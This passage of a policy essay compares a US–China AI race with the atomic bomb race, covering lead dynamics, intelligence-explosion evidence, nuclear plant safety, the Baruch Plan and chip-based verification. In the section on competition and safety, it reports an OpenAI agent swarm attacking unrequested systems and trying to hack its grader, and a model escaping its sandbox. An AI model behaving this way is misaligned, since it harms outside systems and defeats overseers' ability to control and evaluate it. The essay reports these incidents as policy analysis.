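If only a finished weapon counts, the leader has a monopoly for as long as its rival lags behind. The American monopoly lasted a little over 49 months, from the Trinity test to the first Soviet test. Such a threshold makes coming first very valuable, and each month the leader gains by hurrying adds a month of monopoly. It also gives the race an end, because once both sides have a bomb, neither can gain by getting one sooner. They can still compete over the number and size of their bombs, as the superpowers did.

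**Steady doubling.** If capability doubles every *d* months for both sides, the leader is always ahead by the same ratio:

leader ÷ follower = 2^(*L*/*d*)

With a lag of eight months, the ratio is 4 if the doubling time is four months and 2.2 if it is seven. A lag as long as the Soviet Union's 49 months would give a ratio of about 4,900 at today's pace of one doubling every four months, far more than at the pace of most older technologies.

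A race with steady doubling has no finish line, so the leader must keep working to stay ahead, and staking everything on one sprint is less tempting. Whether hurrying helps the leader depends on what causes the follower's lag. If the follower needs eight months to copy each advance, however fast advances come, then cutting the doubling time from four months to two raises the leader's advantage from a factor of 4 to a factor of 16. But if the follower is behind because it has a quarter of the leader's effective compute, the advantage stays at a factor of 4 and the lag shrinks from eight months to four. Racing would then bring both sides to more dangerous systems sooner without changing their relative positions.

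Steady growth can still give the leader a series of short monopolies. A follower eight months behind would fail a test like Zero Energy for about eight months after the leader passed it. The follower would then pass too, while the leader moved on to something harder.

**Self-reinforcing growth.** If AI designs better AI, progress may feed on itself, which the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion in 1965. A simple version makes the speed of progress proportional to the square of capability *C*:

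d*C*/d*t* = *kC*²

Here *k* is a constant. Under steady doubling, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, but here it improves four times as fast. The solution is *C* = 1/(*kT*), where *T* is the time left until the runaway point, at which the formula reaches infinity. A follower on the same path has *T* + *L* left, so its capability is 1/(*k*(*T* + *L*)), and

leader ÷ follower = (*T* + *L*)/*T*

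The table shows an eight-month lead at different distances from the runaway point.

| Months until the leader's runaway point | Months until the leader's capability next doubles | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 |

Two years out, the lead is worth less than it would be under steady doubling every four months, or even every seven. In the last month it is worth more than it would be at either rate, although the lag in months hasn't changed. A follower that waits may therefore wait until it is hopelessly behind. If it understands this, it has reason to act early by speeding up, bargaining or sabotaging the leader.

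The leader has less reason to hurry than it may think, because an intelligence explosion would give it more room for caution just before the most dangerous stage than steady growth would. If it paused for seven months when it was one month from the runaway point, it would still be twice as capable as the follower. If capability instead doubled every four months, the same pause would cut the leader's advantage from 4 times the follower's capability to 1.2 times. The leader could use this extra room only if it trusted its estimate of the follower's position and the follower did not attack during the pause.

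*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains why the formula would fail before AI became infinitely capable. The formula treats improvement as continuous, but in practice an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, a term also used for the interval between rounds of fission. A finite number of steps can't add up to infinity, so capability could become infinite in a finite period only if the generation time shrank towards zero fast enough to fit infinitely many generations into that period.

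Ord thinks the generation time will probably stop falling at some minimum. People can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. In that case, progress would speed up for a while, settle into steady doubling at a faster rate, and then level off as it approached some limit.

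Even so, the lead could become enormous. If the faster doubling took one month and the follower were still eight months behind, the ratio would be 2^8, or 256. The ratio would shrink again once the leader levelled off and the follower caught up. How much the lead mattered would depend on whether the leader could do something irreversible in the meantime.

### The evidence for an intelligence explosion

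The strongest evidence comes from METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 and summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong.

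METR was more confident that progress had accelerated than it was about the cause. It thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The published study was also heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check much of it.

A doubling of speed is a large effect, but an explosion requires the acceleration to reinforce itself, so that each doubling of capability comes sooner than the last. A company that gave all its researchers a very good tool would also speed up once, then continue at the new speed. One comparison between two periods can't distinguish a one-time speedup from self-reinforcing acceleration.

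Whether the acceleration continues depends on two opposing effects, which Ord sets out in a standard model from the economics of growth. More capable AI amounts to more researchers, but new ideas also become harder to find. In the model, AI's efficiency *A* grows at a rate proportional to

*A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

where *λ* measures how much extra research comes from extra researchers and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder. *λ* is at most 1, and lower if the researchers duplicate each other's work. Growth accelerates without limit when *λ* is greater than *β*. To get the squared formula used above, *λ* has to be 1 and *β* has to be 0, meaning that twice as many AI researchers find twice as much and never run short of easy ideas. That is an extreme case. Nobody has measured either number for a laboratory whose researchers are all machines, because there isn't one.

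Other evidence suggests that AI can't yet do the whole job. METR's November update included tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this with training by reinforcement learning, which works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and less well when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Choosing a research direction is a problem of the second kind. If models take over only the research tasks whose results a computer can check, the remaining tasks will increasingly limit how fast research advances.

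In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds a similar gap between benchmarks and actual work. OpenAI and Google have published figures for how long an internal task their models can complete with 80 per cent reliability. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. This is good evidence against reading METR's horizons as a measure of how much of a researcher's job AI can do. AI research could still be accelerating, since a model that can't finish a long project alone may save researchers a lot of time.

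History also gives a reason to distrust curves that rise to infinity. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that a curve of this type fitted two thousand years of world population. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and population growth had already been slowing for decades. The formula had fitted the past well because population did grow faster as it got larger, until families began to have fewer children.

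AI is probably already speeding up AI research, and a period of much faster progress is likely enough that governments should plan for it. A complete runaway is unlikely, for the reasons Ord gives. The evidence can't yet settle whether the faster period would be long enough or fast enough to turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

### Whether a decisive advantage needs a leap

Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap because, if superintelligence improved gradually, other states could build their own and stay roughly level. Those states could also see what was coming and interfere before the leader was strong enough to ignore them. The winner-takes-all case for racing therefore depends on superintelligence arriving suddenly, like the bomb, rather than gradually, like electricity.

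The bomb shows that a leap in capability isn't enough to give the leader a decisive advantage. The United States made the largest jump in the history of explosives and held a monopoly for more than four years, but it still couldn't dictate terms to the Soviet Union. It had too few bombs for most of that time. An advantage is decisive only if the leader can use it before the follower catches up, and that may take longer than gaining the advantage did.

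Gradual progress might also be enough, in principle, to give the leader a decisive advantage. Suppose AI steadily improved a navy's ability to track submarines. At some point the navy could find all of them, and a rival that relied on submarines for its nuclear deterrent would be exposed. The leader would reach that point before the follower, by the length of the lag between them, even without a sudden jump in capability. Katzke and Futerman's claim that rivals would keep up fails here, because a follower that stays at a constant ratio to the leader is still behind.

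Their conclusion still holds for a lag as short as today's. A navy that worked out how to find every submarine would still need years to build and deploy the sensors, and the follower would have the same knowledge within months. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts to disarm a nuclear power even if a superintelligence made them. For the leader to gain a decisive advantage, AI would therefore have to speed up building weapons as well as designing them, or the eight-month lead would have to grow much longer.

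Hacking is the most likely exception, since an attacker needs no new factories and can strike as soon as its model is good enough. But disabling a nuclear arsenal is much harder than breaking into a company's network, and a state that expected such an attack would keep its launch systems off any network the attacker could reach.

### How a rival reacts to gradual progress

Gradual progress in AI could keep a rival calm, because a follower always has what the leader had a few months ago and can use it to find and repair its own weaknesses. Stalin had no older or weaker atomic bomb to fall back on in August 1945. The follower in AI also has no single day on which it must decide how to respond, which may be one reason China answered Mythos with calls for monitoring and laws.

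But a government's plans can change suddenly even if the technology doesn't. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) makes this argument by asking when a Manhattan Project for AGI would work. The United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932 and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew yet what the engineers should build. By 1942 physicists had broken the problem into parts, such as separating uranium and shaping explosives, that thousands of people could work on at once. Extra money achieves little until a country reaches this stage, which Levin and Maas call a runway, and after that it speeds up the work.

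They expect governments to keep asking whether a large enough effort could reach AGI within a few years. As long as the answer is no, governments lose little by cooperating. Once it is yes, each has a strong reason to start a crash programme before its rivals do. A rival could therefore start one without a test or an explosion like Hiroshima happening first.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the runway had probably not yet begun, partly because no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year, which suggested that investors saw no clear path either. They also assumed that only a few rich governments could afford a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Four American companies are already spending more than that, which suggests that the runway has begun. Investors can be wrong, but the companies evidently believe that more spending will bring progress. If Chinese leaders come to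 believe the same about AGI, they may not wait for a demonstration.

Gradual progress also makes it hard to know when to stop. A nuclear treaty can forbid tests or plutonium production, and everyone knows what counts as a violation. Any limit on AI capability would be arbitrary, because each new model is only a little more dangerous and a little more useful than the last. A halt would also leave somebody ahead. With steady doubling, the leader would keep its fourfold advantage whenever the halt came. With self-reinforcing growth, the follower would want to stop early, while it was only slightly behind, and the leader would do better by waiting.

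An early halt would have to come before there was much evidence that growth was running away. Ord shows that a few months of rising growth rates wouldn't be enough to tell, since growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after fits a curve that never reaches infinity. Later evidence would be clearer, but Rendall and colleagues think that a preventive attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

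Governments could try to create a threshold by agreeing to stop when a model passed a particular test. They would need a test on which models improve gradually, so that early partial successes would give some warning. Zero Energy would have been a poor choice, because OpenAI's models went from never solving it to solving it every time.

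## Haste, safety and the failure to agree on control

The Soviet crash programme made many of its workers ill and poisoned a river that thousands of people depended on. It also continued throughout the only serious negotiation over international control of atomic energy, which failed. Neither the injuries nor the failed negotiation had much to do with how a bomb works, so both could happen again in a race to AGI.

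### Chelyabinsk-40 and Hanford

A radiation dose of about 4 sieverts at once kills roughly half of the people who get no treatment, and the international limit for workers today averages 0.02 sieverts a year. In 1949, the year of the first test, workers at the Chelyabinsk-40 reactor received an average of about 0.94 sieverts each. At the neighbouring chemical plant, the average reached about 1.13 sieverts in 1951. Doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in about 1,500 workers. Many also breathed in plutonium dust. In a 2013 analysis of the workers' records, Ethel Gilbert and colleagues attributed 105 of 486 lung cancer deaths to plutonium and another 29 to radiation from outside the body.

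Managers chose some of this exposure. When they shut down the reactor for repairs in January 1949, they had to remove its uranium. The safer way was to drop it through the bottom into a pool of water, but that would have damaged the fuel, and the country had no second load. So workers pulled about 39,000 pieces of radioactive fuel out through the top for reuse. Kurchatov sorted some of them himself. Efim Slavsky, a senior manager at the plant, later said Kurchatov could have died if he had stayed until the job was finished.

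The chemical plant emptied its liquid waste into the Techa, a small river where villagers got their drinking water and fish. Between 1949 and 1956 it released about 2.75 million curies of radioactivity, some 95 per cent of it between March 1950 and November 1951, after the first test, when the plant was making plutonium for an arsenal. About 28,000 people lived along the river. In Metlino, seven kilometres downstream, early reconstructions put the average dose at 1.4 sieverts. The government eventually moved about 7,500 people away but told them little about why. Doctors diagnosed 940 cases of chronic radiation sickness in the riverside villages, though a later review accepted only 66.

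The United States was also in a hurry when DuPont built its plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. Hanford and the Soviet plant, Chelyabinsk-40, had almost the same official dose limit, about a thousandth of a sievert per working day. Hanford mostly kept to its limit, and its workers' recorded doses averaged a few hundredths of a sievert over a career. The average dose at the Soviet reactor in 1949 was about three times the limit. Hanford also put its most radioactive liquid waste into underground tanks from the start, although many of them later leaked. Haste alone therefore doesn't explain the Soviet doses. Under Stalinist rule, managers at Chelyabinsk-40 answered to Beria, and their workers could not resign.

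Hanford is a cleaner test of haste, because the urgency there changed while the political system stayed the same. Irradiated uranium contains iodine-131, which escapes as a gas when workers dissolve the fuel. Children take it in with milk, and it collects in the thyroid. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so a plant can get rid of most of it by storing the fuel before dissolving it. Fifty more days of storage cut the iodine by a factor of 2^(50/8), or about 76.

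In 1945 the army needed plutonium so urgently that Hanford processed irradiated fuel without storing it long enough for more of its iodine-131 to decay. The site released about 555,000 curies of iodine-131 that year, roughly three-quarters of its total up to 1972. Longer storage and better filters then sharply reduced releases. It is less clear how much harm the iodine did. A federal study of 3,440 people who had lived nearby as young children found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease.

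In December 1949, Hanford's operators again dissolved fuel before it had cooled long enough, this time as a deliberate experiment called the Green Run. The fuel had cooled for only 16 days, and dissolving it released about 8,000 curies of iodine. The air force apparently wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plants, which it assumed were also shortening the cooling time.

The historian Kate Brown argues in *Plutopia* (2013) that the two plants were more alike than either country admitted, and estimates that each released at least 200 million curies over four decades. That period is much longer than the race to the first bomb, so her estimate is weak evidence about the effects of haste. But she is right that secrecy protected the managers of both plants. People living near Hanford learned about the iodine only in 1986, when the Department of Energy released some 19,000 pages of records.

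Caution could also save time. The physicists' design for Hanford's first reactor needed about 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont's engineers insisted on 2,004. When reactor poisoning shut the reactor down soon after it started, the engineers could overcome it by adding fuel to the spare channels. Without those channels, the plutonium would probably have been months late.

### Competition and safety at AI companies

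The most direct evidence that competition weakens safety work at AI companies comes from people who did that work. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date, and had sent invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the time testers got with a new model had fallen from months to days. One who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

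OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may well be true, and time is only a rough measure of their quality. The written policies of OpenAI and Anthropic are clearer evidence of competitive pressure, because both companies gave competition as a reason for loosening their commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards for them. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such a promise made little sense for one company while its competitors raced ahead.

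Hatz summarises a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals are especially likely to take risks. In the same model, spending money on safety can raise the overall risk if it makes a developer confident enough to release an immature system sooner.

By September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the leading company, was making the critics' case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and that AI companies had to slow down. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. Amodei admits that similar but milder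 incidents have happened at Anthropic.

The best counter-evidence is that OpenAI, a company in a close race, then gave up some time for safety. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused its most advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test a model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, relays OpenAI's later account, in which the company dates the pause to September instead and says it came "at a real competitive cost".

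The pause was evidently brief or narrow, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan. Pausing costs a company less when it can use the idle chips to serve paying customers.

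Amodei offers a more general defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks companies also compete to be responsible, in what he calls a race to the top. When new employees say they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest in the practice. This is plausible, but it is an executive's account of his own strategy. He concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

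Competition has led AI companies to shorten safety tests and weaken promises, though a frightening accident has made at least one of them slow down for a while. Chelyabinsk-40 had frightening accidents too, but nobody there had the power to stop work. A national AGI project would need to give somebody that power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority to refuse a new training run, a protected channel for staff who disagree, and risk thresholds that would halt development. These rules would be hard to keep if the president believed China was a month behind.

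### A danger that both sides share

The Techa river carried the Soviet atomic programme's waste past Soviet villages, whereas an AI system that escaped its makers' control could do damage in any country with computers. Rendall and colleagues call this the new danger in an AI race, alongside the old dangers of losing the race and starting a war.

The nearest atomic equivalent to the fear of losing control of superintelligence was the fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated that it could not, and the worry had no effect on later diplomacy. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable AI swarm, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

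In 1946 the American bomb threatened the Soviet Union and protected the United States, so any limit on it was a concession by one side to the other. If an AI system might escape, each government has a selfish reason to want the other's laboratories to be careful. The leader even has a reason to share its safety methods with the follower. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, and later with Russia and China. Simple ideas were easier to share than complex systems, which needed close technical cooperation. That cooperation risked exposing secrets, so it required a good deal of trust. AI safety methods are probably more like the complex systems, because a method for controlling a model may reveal how its developer trained it.

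A shared danger helps governments agree on control only if both believe in it. At their September 2026 summit, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, while Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Both sides may also believe in the danger but blame only each other. Amodei writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will run risks that American companies are carefully preventing. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that Amodei contradicts himself by describing AI as something that may escape anyone's control when he writes about safety, but as an obedient weapon of whoever leads when he writes about China. If American leaders share Amodei's view, the danger of losing control becomes another reason to stay ahead.

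### What the Baruch Plan offered

On 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. A committee under Dean Acheson, of the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, had drafted the original plan that March. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version.

Under Baruch's plan, a new international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to plutonium plants. Countries could run harmless ones under licence. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but in stages and after the control system was working. The plan set no dates for these steps. Baruch also insisted that no country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

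Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and only then discuss inspection. The veto would stay. The United States could hardly accept this either, since it would have given up its bombs with no way of knowing whether anyone else was building them.

Moscow had several reasons to refuse. The plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign surveyors at the start, while the United States still had its bombs. The authority would have had a majority friendly to Washington. If the plan had collapsed halfway, American scientists would still have known how to make a bomb, and Soviet scientists would have lost time in developing one. On 1 July, while the delegates were negotiating, the US Navy exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Kurchatov started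 his first reactor on 25 December. Five days later the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

### Whether any offer could have worked

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe attribute the failure to agree on control partly to circumstances. As Hatz summarises their 2021 study, the bomb created a rare period, between 1944 and 1951, in which powerful people seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. Support then declined because of growing hostility between the two countries, worries about sovereignty, political manoeuvring in Washington and too much secrecy, which kept officials from thinking the problem through together. Some of these causes were avoidable. A president who had raised the subject with Stalin before Hiroshima, or chosen a less combative envoy than Baruch, would have had a better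 chance of agreement.

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. In their view, a proposal that locks in one country's lead will never look fair to its rival. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. They therefore expect no broad agreement on AI until the major powers see restraint as in their own interest.

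Boudreaux and colleagues better explain the failure to agree on control in 1946. Holloway supports their explanation, since he judges that Stalin would have wanted a bomb however openly Truman had behaved. A fairer offer might have been harder for Stalin to refuse in public, but he could have accepted it and gone on building a bomb in secret.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker support for waiting until the two sides are equal, because it mostly restrained countries other than the superpowers, which kept adding to their own arsenals for years afterwards. If AI follows that pattern, Washington and Beijing would first agree to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and smaller states, and would limit themselves much later.

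China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in atomic weapons when Baruch presented his plan, six months before Kurchatov had a working reactor. According to the RAND argument, that should make a fair bargain easier to find. But in Stafford and colleagues' model, close rivals take the most risks, so the race may be most dangerous when conditions for negotiating are best.

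### Amodei's plan to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI progresses. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance. In November he added principles for American legislation, including a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and repeated that pausing training was neither feasible nor desirable.

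The first two steps require nothing of China, so the United States, as the leader, would move first, which it refused to do in 1946. But Amodei promises that slowing down would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and he wants to keep the export controls on chips. An agreement that froze both countries where they stood, with China still cut off from the best chips, would look to Beijing much as Baruch's stages looked to Moscow. Bauschard warns that, faced with a large American lead, China might think it was running out of time and act while it still could.

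The second step also can't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Bauschard reports that Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. Suppose that lead is eight months, and American companies halve their speed while Chinese companies keep theirs. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after sixteen months. By then the Americans have made eight months' worth of progress, so they have been delayed by eight months. Slowing by a different amount gives the same total delay, because the lead runs out when the delay equals it. Without an agreement, the delay could exceed eight months only if Chinese companies slowed down too, which they might to some extent, since they learn from American models.

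Moscow's objection also has a domestic version. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Yet Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, two of the competitors with most to lose from a rule that favoured Anthropic, responded warmly. They may have thought that vague principles would not constrain them, or that the government would be stricter.

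### OpenAI's capability limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman also accepted that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, and any limit would have to withstand that pressure.

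Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had put forward a week earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N), and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one-eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that falls fairly smoothly as models improve, so companies could set a limit in advance.

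Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied four days later by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning. Developers calculate perplexity after the first stage of training, when a model has only learned to predict text, and before reinforcement learning teaches it to write programs and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ enormously in what they can do.

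Arms control ran into this problem in 1972, when the superpowers agreed to limit how many missile launchers each could have but not how many warheads each missile could carry, and both then fitted more warheads. Kaplan's objection is strong against perplexity as the only limit, but weaker against Pachocki's original proposal, which would have combined perplexity with other measurements.

A common ceiling avoids the worst feature of Baruch's plan, which would have locked in the leader's advantage. It stops the leader first and lets the follower continue until it reaches the same level. That makes it easier for China to accept and harder for Washington, which would be agreeing to let China catch up. Neither government has had to decide yet, because the proposal is addressed to companies. As Constantin notes, it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would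 happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Pachocki have separately called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, but they would have to persuade governments to create one.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese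 text says "AI". According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun. Neither government has announced any limit on what its companies may build.

The incident channel is a modest step, but it has come early by Cold War standards. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, fourteen years after the first Soviet test and only after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. An incident channel is easy to agree on because neither side gives up any capability, but it would not slow either side down. It would be useful if a swarm like OpenAI's got into Chinese networks, since China's leaders would need to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

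### Checking reactors, models and chips

Checking compliance was hard even for reactors. The committee that drafted the American plan in 1946 concluded that inspectors alone could never be sure a country wasn't diverting uranium, so it wanted an international authority to own the mines and plants. Modern inspectors have better tools. They weigh the nuclear material going into and out of a plant, and they treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Even so, Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites.

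Software makes most of this harder. It can't be weighed and is free to copy, and a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one training a permitted model or serving customers. Rendall and colleagues add that outsiders are bad at judging what a model can do, even when they can use it.

Chips are the best substitute for plutonium as something to control, because only a few companies make them, factories could register each one, and a large cluster draws enough power to be visible. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a national project should work with other countries to develop ways of building the controls into the chips themselves. A chip might, for example, keep a tamper-proof record of how long it had run as part of a large cluster. Inspectors could read this record without seeing the model.

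However, the amount of computing power inspectors have to look for keeps falling. Suppose training a forbidden model takes 100,000 H100s today. If methods improve sixfold a year, training the same model in three years will take only about 460. Even at threefold a year, it will take about 3,700. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb did not fall that fast. Inspectors could probably find a cluster of 100,000 chips, but 460 would fit in an ordinary office building. So limits enforced through chips can delay a given capability for some years but not prevent it permanently.

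President Biden's 2023 reporting rule covered training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan's article disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations, and that outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. A treaty with the same threshold would have missed some of the best models in the world. Estimates of the number of smuggled and rented chips in China also range so widely that inspectors would not know how many to look for.

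Outside evaluators can measure things that chip counts don't show. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that they track how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. METR tried something similar in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR explains there that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

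METR is American, and Anthropic had invited it in. Chinese inspectors would get much less access, as would American inspectors in Beijing. Soviet leaders feared in 1946 that inspectors would map their factories for American bombers. AI laboratories would also have to worry that an inspector who understood their methods could take home much of the knowledge that made them worth inspecting. Counting chips would reveal far less, so the two governments could more easily start with that. They would have to count chips from Chinese factories as well as Nvidia's, preferably before those factories could supply a large unregistered cluster.
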